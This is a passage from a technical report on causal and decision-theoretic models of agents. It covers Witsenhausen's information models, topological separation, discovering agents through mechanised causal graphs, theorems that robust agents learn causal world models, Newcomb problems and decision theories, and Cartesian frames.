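Before the toss, neither history contains the other, so neither choice comes first in structural time. The histories correctly place Alice's choice strictly before Bob's given heads, and Bob's strictly before Alice's given tails.

We can't always tell from them whether anyone can play. Heymann and colleagues illustrate an example of Witsenhausen's with three people who sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each reaches left or right. If two people's hands touch, the third hears a clap. Each person's policy determines which way to reach after a clap and which way after silence.

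Each of the 4³ = 64 combinations of policies gives exactly one consistent outcome. If everyone's choice after silence points the same way around the table, no hands touch. Otherwise exactly one pair of hands touches, and the third person's response to the clap can't make another pair touch. (Heymann and colleagues check only policies that respond differently to a clap and to silence, not constant ones.) But nobody can move first, because each person must first learn whether the other two will touch hands, so the model is solvable but not causal. It still has a factored set model, with six factors and an outcome for each of its 64 elements.

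### Separation without a graph

*Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) uses Witsenhausen's model to describe causes as well as decisions. In an information dependency model, every variable, including the weather, is an agent with its own source of noise. An agent's information may include its own noise and other agents' actions, but not their noise.

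Every structural causal model can be written this way. A variable's information is its noise and its parents, and its policy is the function that determines its value. An intervention changes the variable's information.

An agent's predecessors are the agents whose actions its information depends on. Heymann and colleagues use them to define topological separation, their analogue of d-separation. To test whether Y and Z are separated given a set W:

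1. Divide W between Y and Z, which gives two groups.
2. Add the predecessors of each group's members, then their predecessors, and so on, but never add a member of W.
3. Y and Z are separated if some way of dividing W leaves the two groups with no member in common.

Rain and the umbrella are separated given the forecast, because putting the forecast with rain gives two groups that don't overlap, {rain, forecast} and {umbrella}. The forecast's only predecessor is rain, which is already in its group, and the umbrella's only predecessor is the forecast, which we may not add. The histories we found earlier, {r, f₀, f₁} and {d₁}, come from the blocks of these two groups.

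The test also handles colliders. If rain and a sprinkler independently wet the pavement, they aren't separated given the pavement's wetness, because whichever group contains the pavement must include both of its causes.

On a directed acyclic graph, topological separation is equivalent to d-separation. Part of the proof relies on *Conditional Separation as a Binary Relation. A Coq Assisted Proof* (2021), which extends d-separation to graphs with cycles and expresses it in a form suited to computer-assisted proof. For solvable models with countable sets, topological separation implies independence even when the graph has cycles.

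One of Heymann and colleagues' examples is a noisy variant of the clapping game, with three bits in a loop and two outside bits that each feed into a different loop bit. Under their test, the outside bits are separated given all three loop bits. In a numerical check where each source of noise is 1 with probability 0.1, learning one outside bit doesn't change the probability of the other when all three loop bits are given, but can raise it from 0.1 to 0.474 when only two are. Heymann and colleagues compare their test with σ-separation, an existing test for graphs with cycles, which doesn't seem to detect this independence.

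Heymann and colleagues represent an intervention without a special operator by adding a switch agent, whose value determines whether a variable uses its ordinary information or the information for the intervention. The switch is similar to Dawid's regime indicators. With it in the model, one rule replaces the three rules of do-calculus: if topological separation holds, we may drop the separated variable from the condition.

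The test can also account for an event we know has happened, which is useful when a coin decides who moves first. Suppose Bob has a private hint about which way to go. Before the toss, Alice's choice isn't separated from the hint, because Bob is one of her predecessors and the hint is one of his. Once we know the coin landed heads, Alice has no predecessors, so her choice is independent of the hint.

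## Finding decision and utility nodes in a causal model

The factored set for the umbrella didn't mark which factors were the decision or which variable was the utility, so we had to supply both labels. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how experiments can sometimes supply them. It starts from the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

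### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but there is ice, so its final position (X) is the chosen square with probability 0.75 and the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left.

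Suppose we watch the mouse after it has learned this, and it always goes right. The causal Bayesian network is D → X → U, with a table for D that gives "right" probability 1. A clockwork mouse that always rolls to the right has the same network. Moving either mouse to the left square in a single trial doesn't distinguish them, because each has already made its move.

They come apart if we change the ice or the cheese for many trials, so that a living mouse has time to learn:

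| Probability of reaching the chosen square | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Utility of right | Utility of left | Living mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |

A mechanised graph records this difference. It gives each variable V an extra parent M_V, the variable's mechanism, whose value is the table or function that determines V from its other parents. For the living mouse, arrows run from M_X and M_U to M_D, because its policy responds to the ice and the location of the cheese. No arrows enter M_X or M_U, since training the mouse to go left wouldn't move the cheese or melt the ice. The clockwork mouse's graph has no arrows between mechanisms.

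Mechanism nodes resemble the regime indicators from the drug trial, but arrows can now join them. (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses such graphs for Newcomb's problem, where somebody predicts the decision.)

### From experiments to labels

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse only cares about the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from M_W to M_V terminal if it passes two tests:

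- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after we stop W's children from responding to W.
- V's mechanism no longer responds once we stop V's children from responding to V.

The arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal. It passes the first test because U has no children, and the second because a mouse whose choice doesn't affect its position has no reason to change its policy. The arrow from M_X to M_D fails the first test because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if it got the same amount of cheese in either square.

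The whole procedure goes from experiments to an influence diagram:

1. Take each ordered pair of nodes, including mechanisms. Hold all the other nodes fixed and vary the first node of the pair. If this ever changes the distribution of the second, draw an arrow.
2. Repeat the experiments on mechanisms with the relevant children cut off, and mark the terminal arrows.
3. Label V a decision if a terminal arrow enters M_V, and label W a utility if a terminal arrow leaves M_W. All other variables are chance nodes.
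4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, and then delete the mechanisms.

This makes D the decision, U the utility and X a chance node for the mouse, but leaves an ordinary causal Bayesian network for the clockwork mouse.

We can also go back from an influence diagram to a mechanised graph. For a decision D and any other node V, we give V an extra parent and apply the d-separation test from the definition of solubility. If V fails the test, we draw an arrow from M_V to M_D. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path from D reaches it without passing through another. (The published pseudocode omits the requirement that V be a utility, although the text includes it. Without it, the mouse's position would become a utility too.)

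### When the labels are right

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Directed paths from its decisions to its utilities link them all into one group, separate from every other agent's group.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent makes the best possible decision in every situation, given the other agents' policies.
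- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- We can change any variable's mechanism to any deterministic function of its parents.

To prove that the procedure finds a decision D, we choose a path from D to a utility U and make each variable on it copy the one before, so that U is 1 exactly when D is 1. The agent then chooses 1. If we reverse the last step, the agent chooses 0, so there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. If we cut D off from its children, all choices become equally good and the tie-breaking rule stops the agent's choice from changing with M_U, so the arrow is terminal.

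The second and fourth assumptions are strong. Together they mean that the system contains only perfect optimisers and things that never adapt for the sake of their consequences. We can then use the theorem to distinguish the two. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions whose policies respond to our changes, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

Translating an influence diagram into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram, but translating a mechanised graph into an influence diagram and back can lose arrows that enter the mechanisms of chance or utility nodes. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a program recommends content, which may change the user's opinions. Its utility is the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. In the influence diagram, no path leads from the recommendation through the changed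 opinions to utility, so *Agent Incentives* concluded that the program has no incentive to influence them. But if the click predictor was trained on past users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictor, which would then change the program's policy. The influence diagram is the same whether or not the predictor depends on users' reactions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such graphical tests are reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of chance or utility nodes.

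The procedure can also correct a hand-drawn diagram. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If we treat only the critic as an agent, its objective seems to be accurate prediction rather than higher reward. The procedure also labels the actor as an agent, and together the two do work to raise the reward.

### Wrong labels and missing ones

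The procedure gives wrong results when the first assumption fails. For example, if a person and a robot share a utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

The procedure can also miss an agent entirely. Suppose Ann decides each evening where to leave food, and a cat decides where to sleep before it can find out where the food is. The cat wants to sleep near the food, and Ann wants the cat on the porch. Ann can't affect where the cat sleeps tonight, but if she always leaves food on the porch, the cat will learn to sleep there. The procedure holds the cat's policy fixed while it varies what Ann wants, so she has no reason to change where she leaves the food. It therefore labels both her decision and her utility as chance nodes. Kenton and colleagues describe a case with this structure and leave it to future work.

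A thermostat gets no label either, because it won't adapt if we rewire the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. The same goes for a program trained by reinforcement learning, because its policy is frozen once training stops and only the training process would adapt.

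Finally, the labels depend on which variables we include. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

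Each row is a reasonable description of the same events, so the modeller still has to choose which variables to use. Once they are chosen, experiments can determine which to label as decisions and which as utilities.

### Why the mouse needs extra factors

Researchers in causal machine learning often assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. Kenton and colleagues point out that agents violate this assumption. A factored set model makes a similar assumption, because we can choose the probabilities of its factors separately. We derive the consequences for factored sets in this report, and they are not a published result.

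A factored set model of the mouse has three binary factors, for the mouse's choice, whether it slips, and where the cheese is, so it has 2³ = 8 elements. The model fits the trained mouse when the cheese is usually on the right and the retrained mouse when the cheese is usually on the left. But it also fits a mouse that keeps going right after the cheese has moved, because nothing in the model connects the probability of the choice with the probabilities of the other two factors.

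We can see the problem in data if half the trials come from each condition. The mouse goes right when the cheese is usually on the right and left when it is usually on the left, so its choice matches the location of the cheese in 90% of trials. In the model, the choice and the location have disjoint histories, so they must be independent. Each is "right" half the time, so they should match in only 50% of trials.

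To cover both conditions, we need a factor for the mechanism itself. If we let the ice vary too, the recipe for Bayesian networks gives these factors:

| What the factors settle | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| The side where the cheese usually is | 1 |
| Whether the ice usually reverses the mouse's move | 1 |
| Where the cheese is this time, for each usual side | 2 |
| Whether the mouse slips this time, for each kind of ice | 2 |
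| What the mouse chooses, for each combination of usual side and ice | 4 |

The model now has ten binary factors and 1,024 elements. The choice and the location can be dependent because their histories both contain the factor for the cheese's usual side. The four factors in the last row form a policy block like the one in the umbrella model, with mechanisms in place of observations.

This allows the mouse to adapt but doesn't require it to. The four choice factors can have any probabilities, including those of the clockwork mouse, so we still have to assume separately that the mouse maximises utility. The model also covers only the conditions we listed.

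When two agents learn from each other's policies, arrows between their mechanisms form a loop. As with Witsenhausen's model, a factored set can still represent these mechanisms if the loop always has exactly one solution.

### Recovering the network from the policies

The mouse experiments check only whether a policy changes. The exact point at which it changes can also reveal the probabilities in the model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent's policies can determine the whole causal Bayesian network beneath its influence diagram if the agent does well after enough different changes to its environment.

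The analysis covers a single decision and a single known utility function. The decision must not affect utility through any chance node, and there must be no policy that is best in every environment. The umbrella decision meets these conditions, but the mouse's doesn't, because it affects utility through the mouse's position.

The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or swapping two of its values. We can also mix interventions, performing one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows the mixture but not which intervention we drew. We can also hide observations from the agent.

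For almost all diagrams of this kind, the optimal policies for all such mixtures determine the graph and the probability tables for every ancestor of utility. The exceptions need an exact coincidence, such as a variable that affects utility without ever affecting the comparison between actions. (Richens and Everitt illustrate the exceptions with a utility equal to the decision plus a random quantity. But the highest decision is then best in every environment, so their conditions already exclude it.)

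We can apply the proof's method to the umbrella example. With our utilities, the person takes the umbrella exactly when the probability of rain is above 2/9. Let r be the unknown probability of rain. We hide the forecast, then leave the weather alone with probability q and make it dry otherwise, so the probability of rain becomes qr. As we raise q from 0, the person starts taking the umbrella at q ≈ 0.741. At that point qr = 2/9, so r ≈ (2/9) / 0.741 ≈ 0.3.

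Two more experiments, in which the person sees a rain forecast, give the forecast's accuracy:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Policy switches at q | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it rain | Make it dry and issue a rain forecast | 0.263 | A rain forecast has probability 0.8 in the rain |
| Make it dry | Make it rain and issue a rain forecast | 0.946 | A rain forecast has probability 0.2 on a dry day |

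In the top row, for example, the probability of rain after a rain forecast is 0.8q / (0.8q + 1 − q), which equals 2/9 when q = 0.263. Making it rain changes the forecast, so there is an arrow from rain to forecast. Fixing the hidden forecast leaves the switching point in the weather experiment at 0.741, so there is no arrow in the other direction. We have recovered the network by observing only the person's choices.

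The general proof starts with the parents of utility and works back through their ancestors. At each step, it fixes enough of the other variables that the switching point depends on only one unknown probability. (In the simplified proof, Richens and Everitt swap the actions on either side of the switching point. The full proof has them the right way round.)

Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows some regret, the difference between the best possible expected utility and what the agent achieves. If the person's regret is at most 0.02 for every mixture, they may switch anywhere between q = 0.67 and q = 0.81, and our estimate of the probability of rain could be anything from 0.27 to 0.33. When regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows linearly with it, so halving the regret roughly halves this range. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows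 for weak effects.

Conversely, anyone who knows the causal network can work out the optimal policy for every such change and for any utility that depends on the same variables. The network and the full set of optimal policies therefore contain the same information about interventions.

Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with a two-valued decision and two hidden two-valued variables, X and Y. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random. Whenever the worse action was within the allowed regret, the simulated agent picked one of the two actions at random. With a regret limit of 30% of the original difference in expected utility between the actions, the method identified the arrow's direction correctly in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging, but the test was small. The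 method was given the utilities, could intervene on both hidden variables, and had only two graphs to choose between.

### What an agent has to know

The theorem needs a policy for every changed environment, not just the current one. If someone takes an umbrella only after a rain forecast, we can infer that the probability of rain is above 2/9 after that forecast and below 2/9 after a dry one, but little else. If the agent retrains after each change, its knowledge may come from the new environment, so Richens and Everitt focus on agents that adapt without retraining. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every change.

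The theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most real tasks. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) makes this criticism and notes that the theorem covers only one agent and one decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory.

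The mouse example shows that such a theorem needs some extra condition if it uses only local interventions. Let p be the probability that the mouse reaches the square it chose. For any mixture of interventions on its position and the cheese, the advantage of going right is 2p − 1 times a number that doesn't depend on p. A mouse that slips 25% of the time and one that slips 40% of the time therefore always make the same choices, so we can't tell them apart by their policies. Their choices can differ if going right takes effort that lowers the mouse's utility by 0.1. The mouse that slips 25% of the time then goes right only if the cheese is there with probability above 0.6, while the one that slips 40% of the time needs a probability above 0.75.

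We can also change the agent's goals instead of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment and can pursue goals with up to n steps. We ask it to try an action n times, after first betting on whether a particular result will occur at most k times or more than k times. The value of k at which its bet changes reveals the probability P of that result. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in P is at most

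√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 201 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.05. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

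An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. To plan, the agent needs only the joint probabilities of the next X and Y after each action. These probabilities usually fit both X → Y and Y → X, but an agent that has to cope with interventions on X and Y must know which arrow is correct.

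*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result about goals to agents that choose at random and do well only on average. If the agent can't see the full state, its behaviour may not reveal the environment's probabilities, but its memory must distinguish histories that require different predictions. Nayebi also proves that even perfect performance doesn't generally reveal counterfactuals. The useless drug and the reversing drug from the trial show why, because they share a causal network and a doctor who knows only that network would treat patients the same way with either drug.

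None of these theorems requires an agent to contain anything that looks like a graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares 1,240 trained models of multi-agent environments. Models with more accurate causal graphs performed better in new conditions, but only because stronger interventions in the training data improved both graph accuracy and performance. Among models trained with equally strong interventions, graph accuracy made no difference, and a model without a graph did just as well on the same data.

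## Newcomb problems, where the policy affects what is observed

In a Newcomb problem, the policy responds to the environment, as the mouse's does, but the environment also responds to the policy, because someone has predicted what the person will do. In the transparent version, the person sees two open boxes. The small one always holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large one if and only if they expected that the person, seeing it full, would take only that box. The person can take the large box or both. We assume at first that the predictor is never wrong.

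### Why an ordinary influence diagram fails

The person sees the contents of the large box before choosing, so the diagram needs an information link from contents to decision. In an influence diagram, the probability of what a person observes before a decision doesn't depend on their policy for that decision. For example, a forecast of rain had probability 0.38 under all four umbrella policies. But the large box is certain to be full under some policies and empty under others. Making the contents depend on the person's behaviour would require an arrow from decision to contents, which would create a cycle.

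Allowing the cycle doesn't help, because the arrow would make the contents depend on what the person does, not on what they would do if the box were full. Suppose the predictor fills the large box exactly when the person takes it alone. A policy of taking both boxes when the large one is full, and only the large one when it is empty, then has no consistent outcome, while the opposite policy has two. The model therefore isn't solvable in Witsenhausen's sense.

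*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses two solutions. Christopher Meacham's is to forbid the troublesome policies. The other, which the paper adopts, is the rule we started with, in which the predictor considers only the response to a full box, so every policy has exactly one outcome.

### Four elements

A factored set for this problem needs two binary factors. Let f be the person's choice if the large box is full and e their choice if it is empty.

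| f | e | Large box | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | full | large box only | $1,000,000 |
| large box only | both | full | large box only | $1,000,000 |
| both | large box only | empty | large box only | $0 |
| both | both | empty | both | $1,000 |

Nobody gets $1,001,000, because anyone who would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one.

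The contents have the history {f} and the act has the history {f, e}, so the contents come strictly before the act in structural time. The contents depend on the policy, but this creates no loop because they depend on only one part of it. In an interview with Filan, Garrabrant hoped that a coarse prediction of a choice could come before the choice itself, and this is a small example. He also said that the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the large box is closed, isn't truly loopy. The loops appear when the person can see the prediction and might do the opposite.

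### What it means to observe something

Garrabrant defines observation without arrows. Let A be a variable for the agent's options, E an event, and W a variable that records everything the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if

1. A is structurally independent of whether E happens, and
2. A is structurally independent of W given that E does not happen.

The agent can then safely choose as if E happens. The choice can't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about.

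To observe a variable X with several values, A must be structurally independent of X. We must also be able to split A into one part for each value of X, so that each part is structurally independent of W given that X does not have that part's value.

The umbrella policy passes this test for the forecast. Let W record the weather, the forecast and whether the person takes the umbrella. The policy has the history {d₀, d₁} and the forecast has {r, f₀, f₁}, which are disjoint. We split the policy into its two coins:

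| Part of the policy | History | History of W given the other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| d₁, for a rain forecast | {d₁} | {r, f₀, f₁, d₀} |
| d₀, for a dry forecast | {d₀} | {r, f₀, f₁, d₁} |

The histories in each row are disjoint, so the policy observes the forecast.

The same argument works for any decision in an ordinary influence diagram. The graph has no cycles, so the decision's coins are not in the history of anything the person sees. Each coin matters only when its own observation occurs. The standard translation therefore turns every information link into an observation in Garrabrant's sense. (This is our derivation, not a published theorem.)

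The policy doesn't take the weather as an input. On a dry day the forecast may be right or wrong, so both d₀ and d₁ can affect whether the person takes the umbrella.

We solved the umbrella diagram by finding the best response to each forecast separately. This works because the policy doesn't change how likely each forecast is, and each response matters only after its own forecast. The method fails in Newcomb problems because the policy affects what is observed.

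### Two ways to fail

In transparent Newcomb, the policy doesn't observe the contents, because f is in the history of both the policy and the contents. A person whose policy is to take both boxes finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Choosing the best response to each observation separately leads to this policy, because taking both boxes seems to gain $1,000 whether the large box is full or empty.

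The failure involves only f. The choice e is structurally independent of the contents and has no effect when the box is full, so e does observe that the box is empty. Someone who sees an empty box can reason in the ordinary way and take both boxes.

Counterfactual mugging fails for a different reason. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays them $10,000, but only if they would have handed over the $100 after tails. The factors are the coin (c) and whether the person would pay if asked (p).

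| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 |

The person can't influence the coin, so p is structurally independent of it. But for the person to observe tails, p must also make no difference after heads, and it does make a difference there because it decides whether the person gets $10,000. A person who sees tails and treats heads as irrelevant will refuse, since paying only loses $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

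This failure depends on what the person cares about. If W recorded only the coin and whether the person paid $100, p would have no effect on W after heads, and p would observe tails.

An ordinary influence diagram also can't represent this problem with a link from coin to decision, even though there is no cycle. If the coin lands heads, the decision node contains what the person does after heads, but the prize depends on what they would have done after tails.

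One objection in the discussion of Nesov's post is that an opposite predictor, "No-mega", is just as conceivable. No-mega pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the person meets No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy when 4,950(1 − q) > 10,000q, or q is below about 0.33. (A commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, by using a payment of $1,000 instead of $100.) Nesov's calculation isn't wrong, but the best policy depends on how likely each predictor was to begin with.

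### A policy node that the predictor reads

We can repair the diagrams by adding a node for the policy. In transparent Newcomb, arrows go from the policy to the contents and the act, and the arrow from the contents to the act remains. There is no cycle, because the predictor now responds to the policy rather than the act.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. It draws none from the act, which comes too late to affect the prediction. The arrow from the decision theory means that if an intervention changed that theory, the predictor would change the prediction accordingly.

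The repaired graph doesn't determine what to do. For the ordinary problem with a closed box, Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, found that the two standard answers presuppose different Bayesian networks for the choice and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues instead use one kind of graph and vary the calculation. They use mechanised graphs, where the decision's mechanism is the policy and an arrow runs from it to the mechanism of the prediction. They then compare three decision theories:

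- Evidential decision theory conditions on the act and on what the agent has observed.
- Causal decision theory sets the act from outside, given what the agent has observed.
- Functional decision theory sets the whole policy from outside and doesn't condition on observations.

Theories that evaluate whole policies in this way are called updateless. To distinguish them from the other theories, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. This adds a third factor to the factored set, which represents whether the predictor makes a mistake.

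| If full | If empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| large box only | both | $990,010 |
| large box only | large box only | $990,000 |
| both | both | $11,000 |
| both | large box only | $10,010 |

Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes whatever the person sees, for an expected $11,000. An updateless theory recommends the top row. (MacDermott and colleagues give the $11,000 in their text, but their footnote calculates it as 99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, which is $10,990. The text is right, because a person who takes both boxes when the large one is full gets $1,001,000.)

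If the large box is closed, evidential decision theory recommends taking only that box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. The expected payoff is $990,000. Being able to see inside lowers the expected payoff by $979,000 for someone who follows the theory, whereas in an ordinary influence diagram an extra observation never lowers the best expected utility. Someone who chooses a whole policy instead gains $10 in expectation from seeing inside, because they can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left the large box empty.

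A third problem separates functional decision theory from an updateless version of causal decision theory. Two programs with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Intervening on the physical result of compiling one program does not affect the other. MacDermott and colleagues call an intervention logical if it changes what the source code compiles to everywhere, which changes both programs.

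| Decision theory | Closed box | Transparent box, seen full | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | large box only | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Updateless evidential | large box only | large box only | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | large box only | large box only | defect |
| Functional | large box only | large box only | cooperate |

(In one sentence, MacDermott and colleagues have causal decision theory take only the large box in the transparent problem, but their argument and their own summary have it take both.)

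Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in being updateless and in using logical interventions. Only the updatelessness matters for the transparent box, but *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) emphasises the logical interventions, which it describes as surgery on a logical fact about the agent's decision function instead of a physical fact about the agent's body. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to learn the effects of logical interventions from experiments. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a substitute, since it needs only correlations and gives the same answers in all three problems.

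### Does the repaired diagram match the factored set?

If the predictor is never wrong, the repaired diagram and the four-element factored set give the same contents, act and payoff for every policy, but they differ on what else could have happened.

The standard translation of the repaired diagram has a four-valued factor for the policy, four coins for the contents and eight for the act, which makes 4 × 2¹² = 16,384 elements. If the person always follows their policy, every coin has a certain outcome, so only four elements have positive probability, one for each row of our first table.

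The remaining elements matter to a causal decision theorist, who asks what would happen if the person took both boxes while the contents stayed the same. In the large set, we answer this by fixing all eight of the act's coins at "both". If the large box is full, the person then gets $1,001,000. The small set has no element in which the person takes both boxes and the large one is full. If we remove the history of the contents from that of the act, only e remains, and no value of e produces that combination. The smallest model of the reversing drug had the same problem.

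The small set is therefore enough for choosing a policy, but it can't represent the causal decision theorist's question. This isn't evidence that the question is misguided, because we left out the elements needed to answer it. The same limitation applies to the twins, since a factored set that treats the two programs' policies as copies doesn't let us change one without the other. To represent the physical intervention, we need separate factors for what each program does.

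The models can also differ about people who choose at random. In the small set, the predictor knows the value of f, so the prediction is right even if the person tosses a coin. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor that reads only the probability p that the agent takes one box. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. When p = 1/2, this is 1/2 for any α, so the prediction is right only half the time if the agent's choice is a separate draw. To represent this predictor, a factored set needs a factor for p, as the mouse's model needed factors for its mechanisms.

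### Frames that have forgotten their agent

Before factored sets, Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which start from the division between an agent and its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of possible worlds as a set of options for the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that maps each option and state to the resulting world. We can write a frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. The table for counterfactual mugging is a frame if each entry also records how the coin landed.

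Garrabrant points out that a factored set model with two factors is in effect a frame without a label for which factor is the agent. If we swap the rows and columns of the mugging table, we get a frame in which the coin is the agent and the person's willingness to pay is the environment. This frame has the same factored set as the original.

In transparent Newcomb, treating only one of the two factors as the agent gives the wrong frame. If f is the agent, the person's own choice on seeing an empty box becomes the environment. The frame for the whole person has four rows, one for each policy, and one column.

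*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides, defines observation for frames in terms of conditional policies. An agent can observe an event if, for any two of its options, it has a third that gives the same world as the first whenever the event happens and the same world as the second whenever it doesn't. It follows that if the environment has at least one state, no agent can observe an event it controls, meaning one it can both guarantee and prevent.

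The person in transparent Newcomb can't observe whether the large box is full, because they control whether it is. They can't combine "get the outcome of a two-boxer if the box is full" with "get the outcome of a one-boxer if it is empty", because the large box is empty for a two-boxer and full for a one-boxer, so either outcome would contradict its own condition.

In counterfactual mugging, the person doesn't control the coin, but the frame lacks a row that combines getting the $10,000 after heads with refusing to pay after tails. Somebody who observed the coin could choose that combination. The two problems fail the frame definition for the same reasons that they fail the definition for factored sets.

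The definitions are not always equivalent, however. In one of Garrabrant's frames, a person sees the weather itself before deciding whether to take the umbrella. The frame has two columns, rain and sun, and a row for each of the four policies. By the definition for frames, the person observes the weather, because the rows include every combination of responses. If we turn this frame into a factored set with one factor for the weather and one for the policy, the person no longer observes the weather by the definition for factored sets. This is because any nontrivial part of the policy has the whole policy factor as its history, and this factor also affects whether the person takes the umbrella in the sun.

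We can fix this by splitting the policy into separate coins for rain and sun, as in the umbrella model. So a factored set doesn't record which factor is the agent, and a frame leaves out how the agent's choice divides into factors.

Observation in a frame also has little to do with the senses. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* extends the weather example with a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, because if the meteor strikes, the agent's options make no difference.

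Garrabrant thinks factored sets account for time better than frames, which mostly fail to capture it. But in the interview with Filan, Garrabrant admitted to being somewhat more confused about how to define an agent after moving to factored sets.
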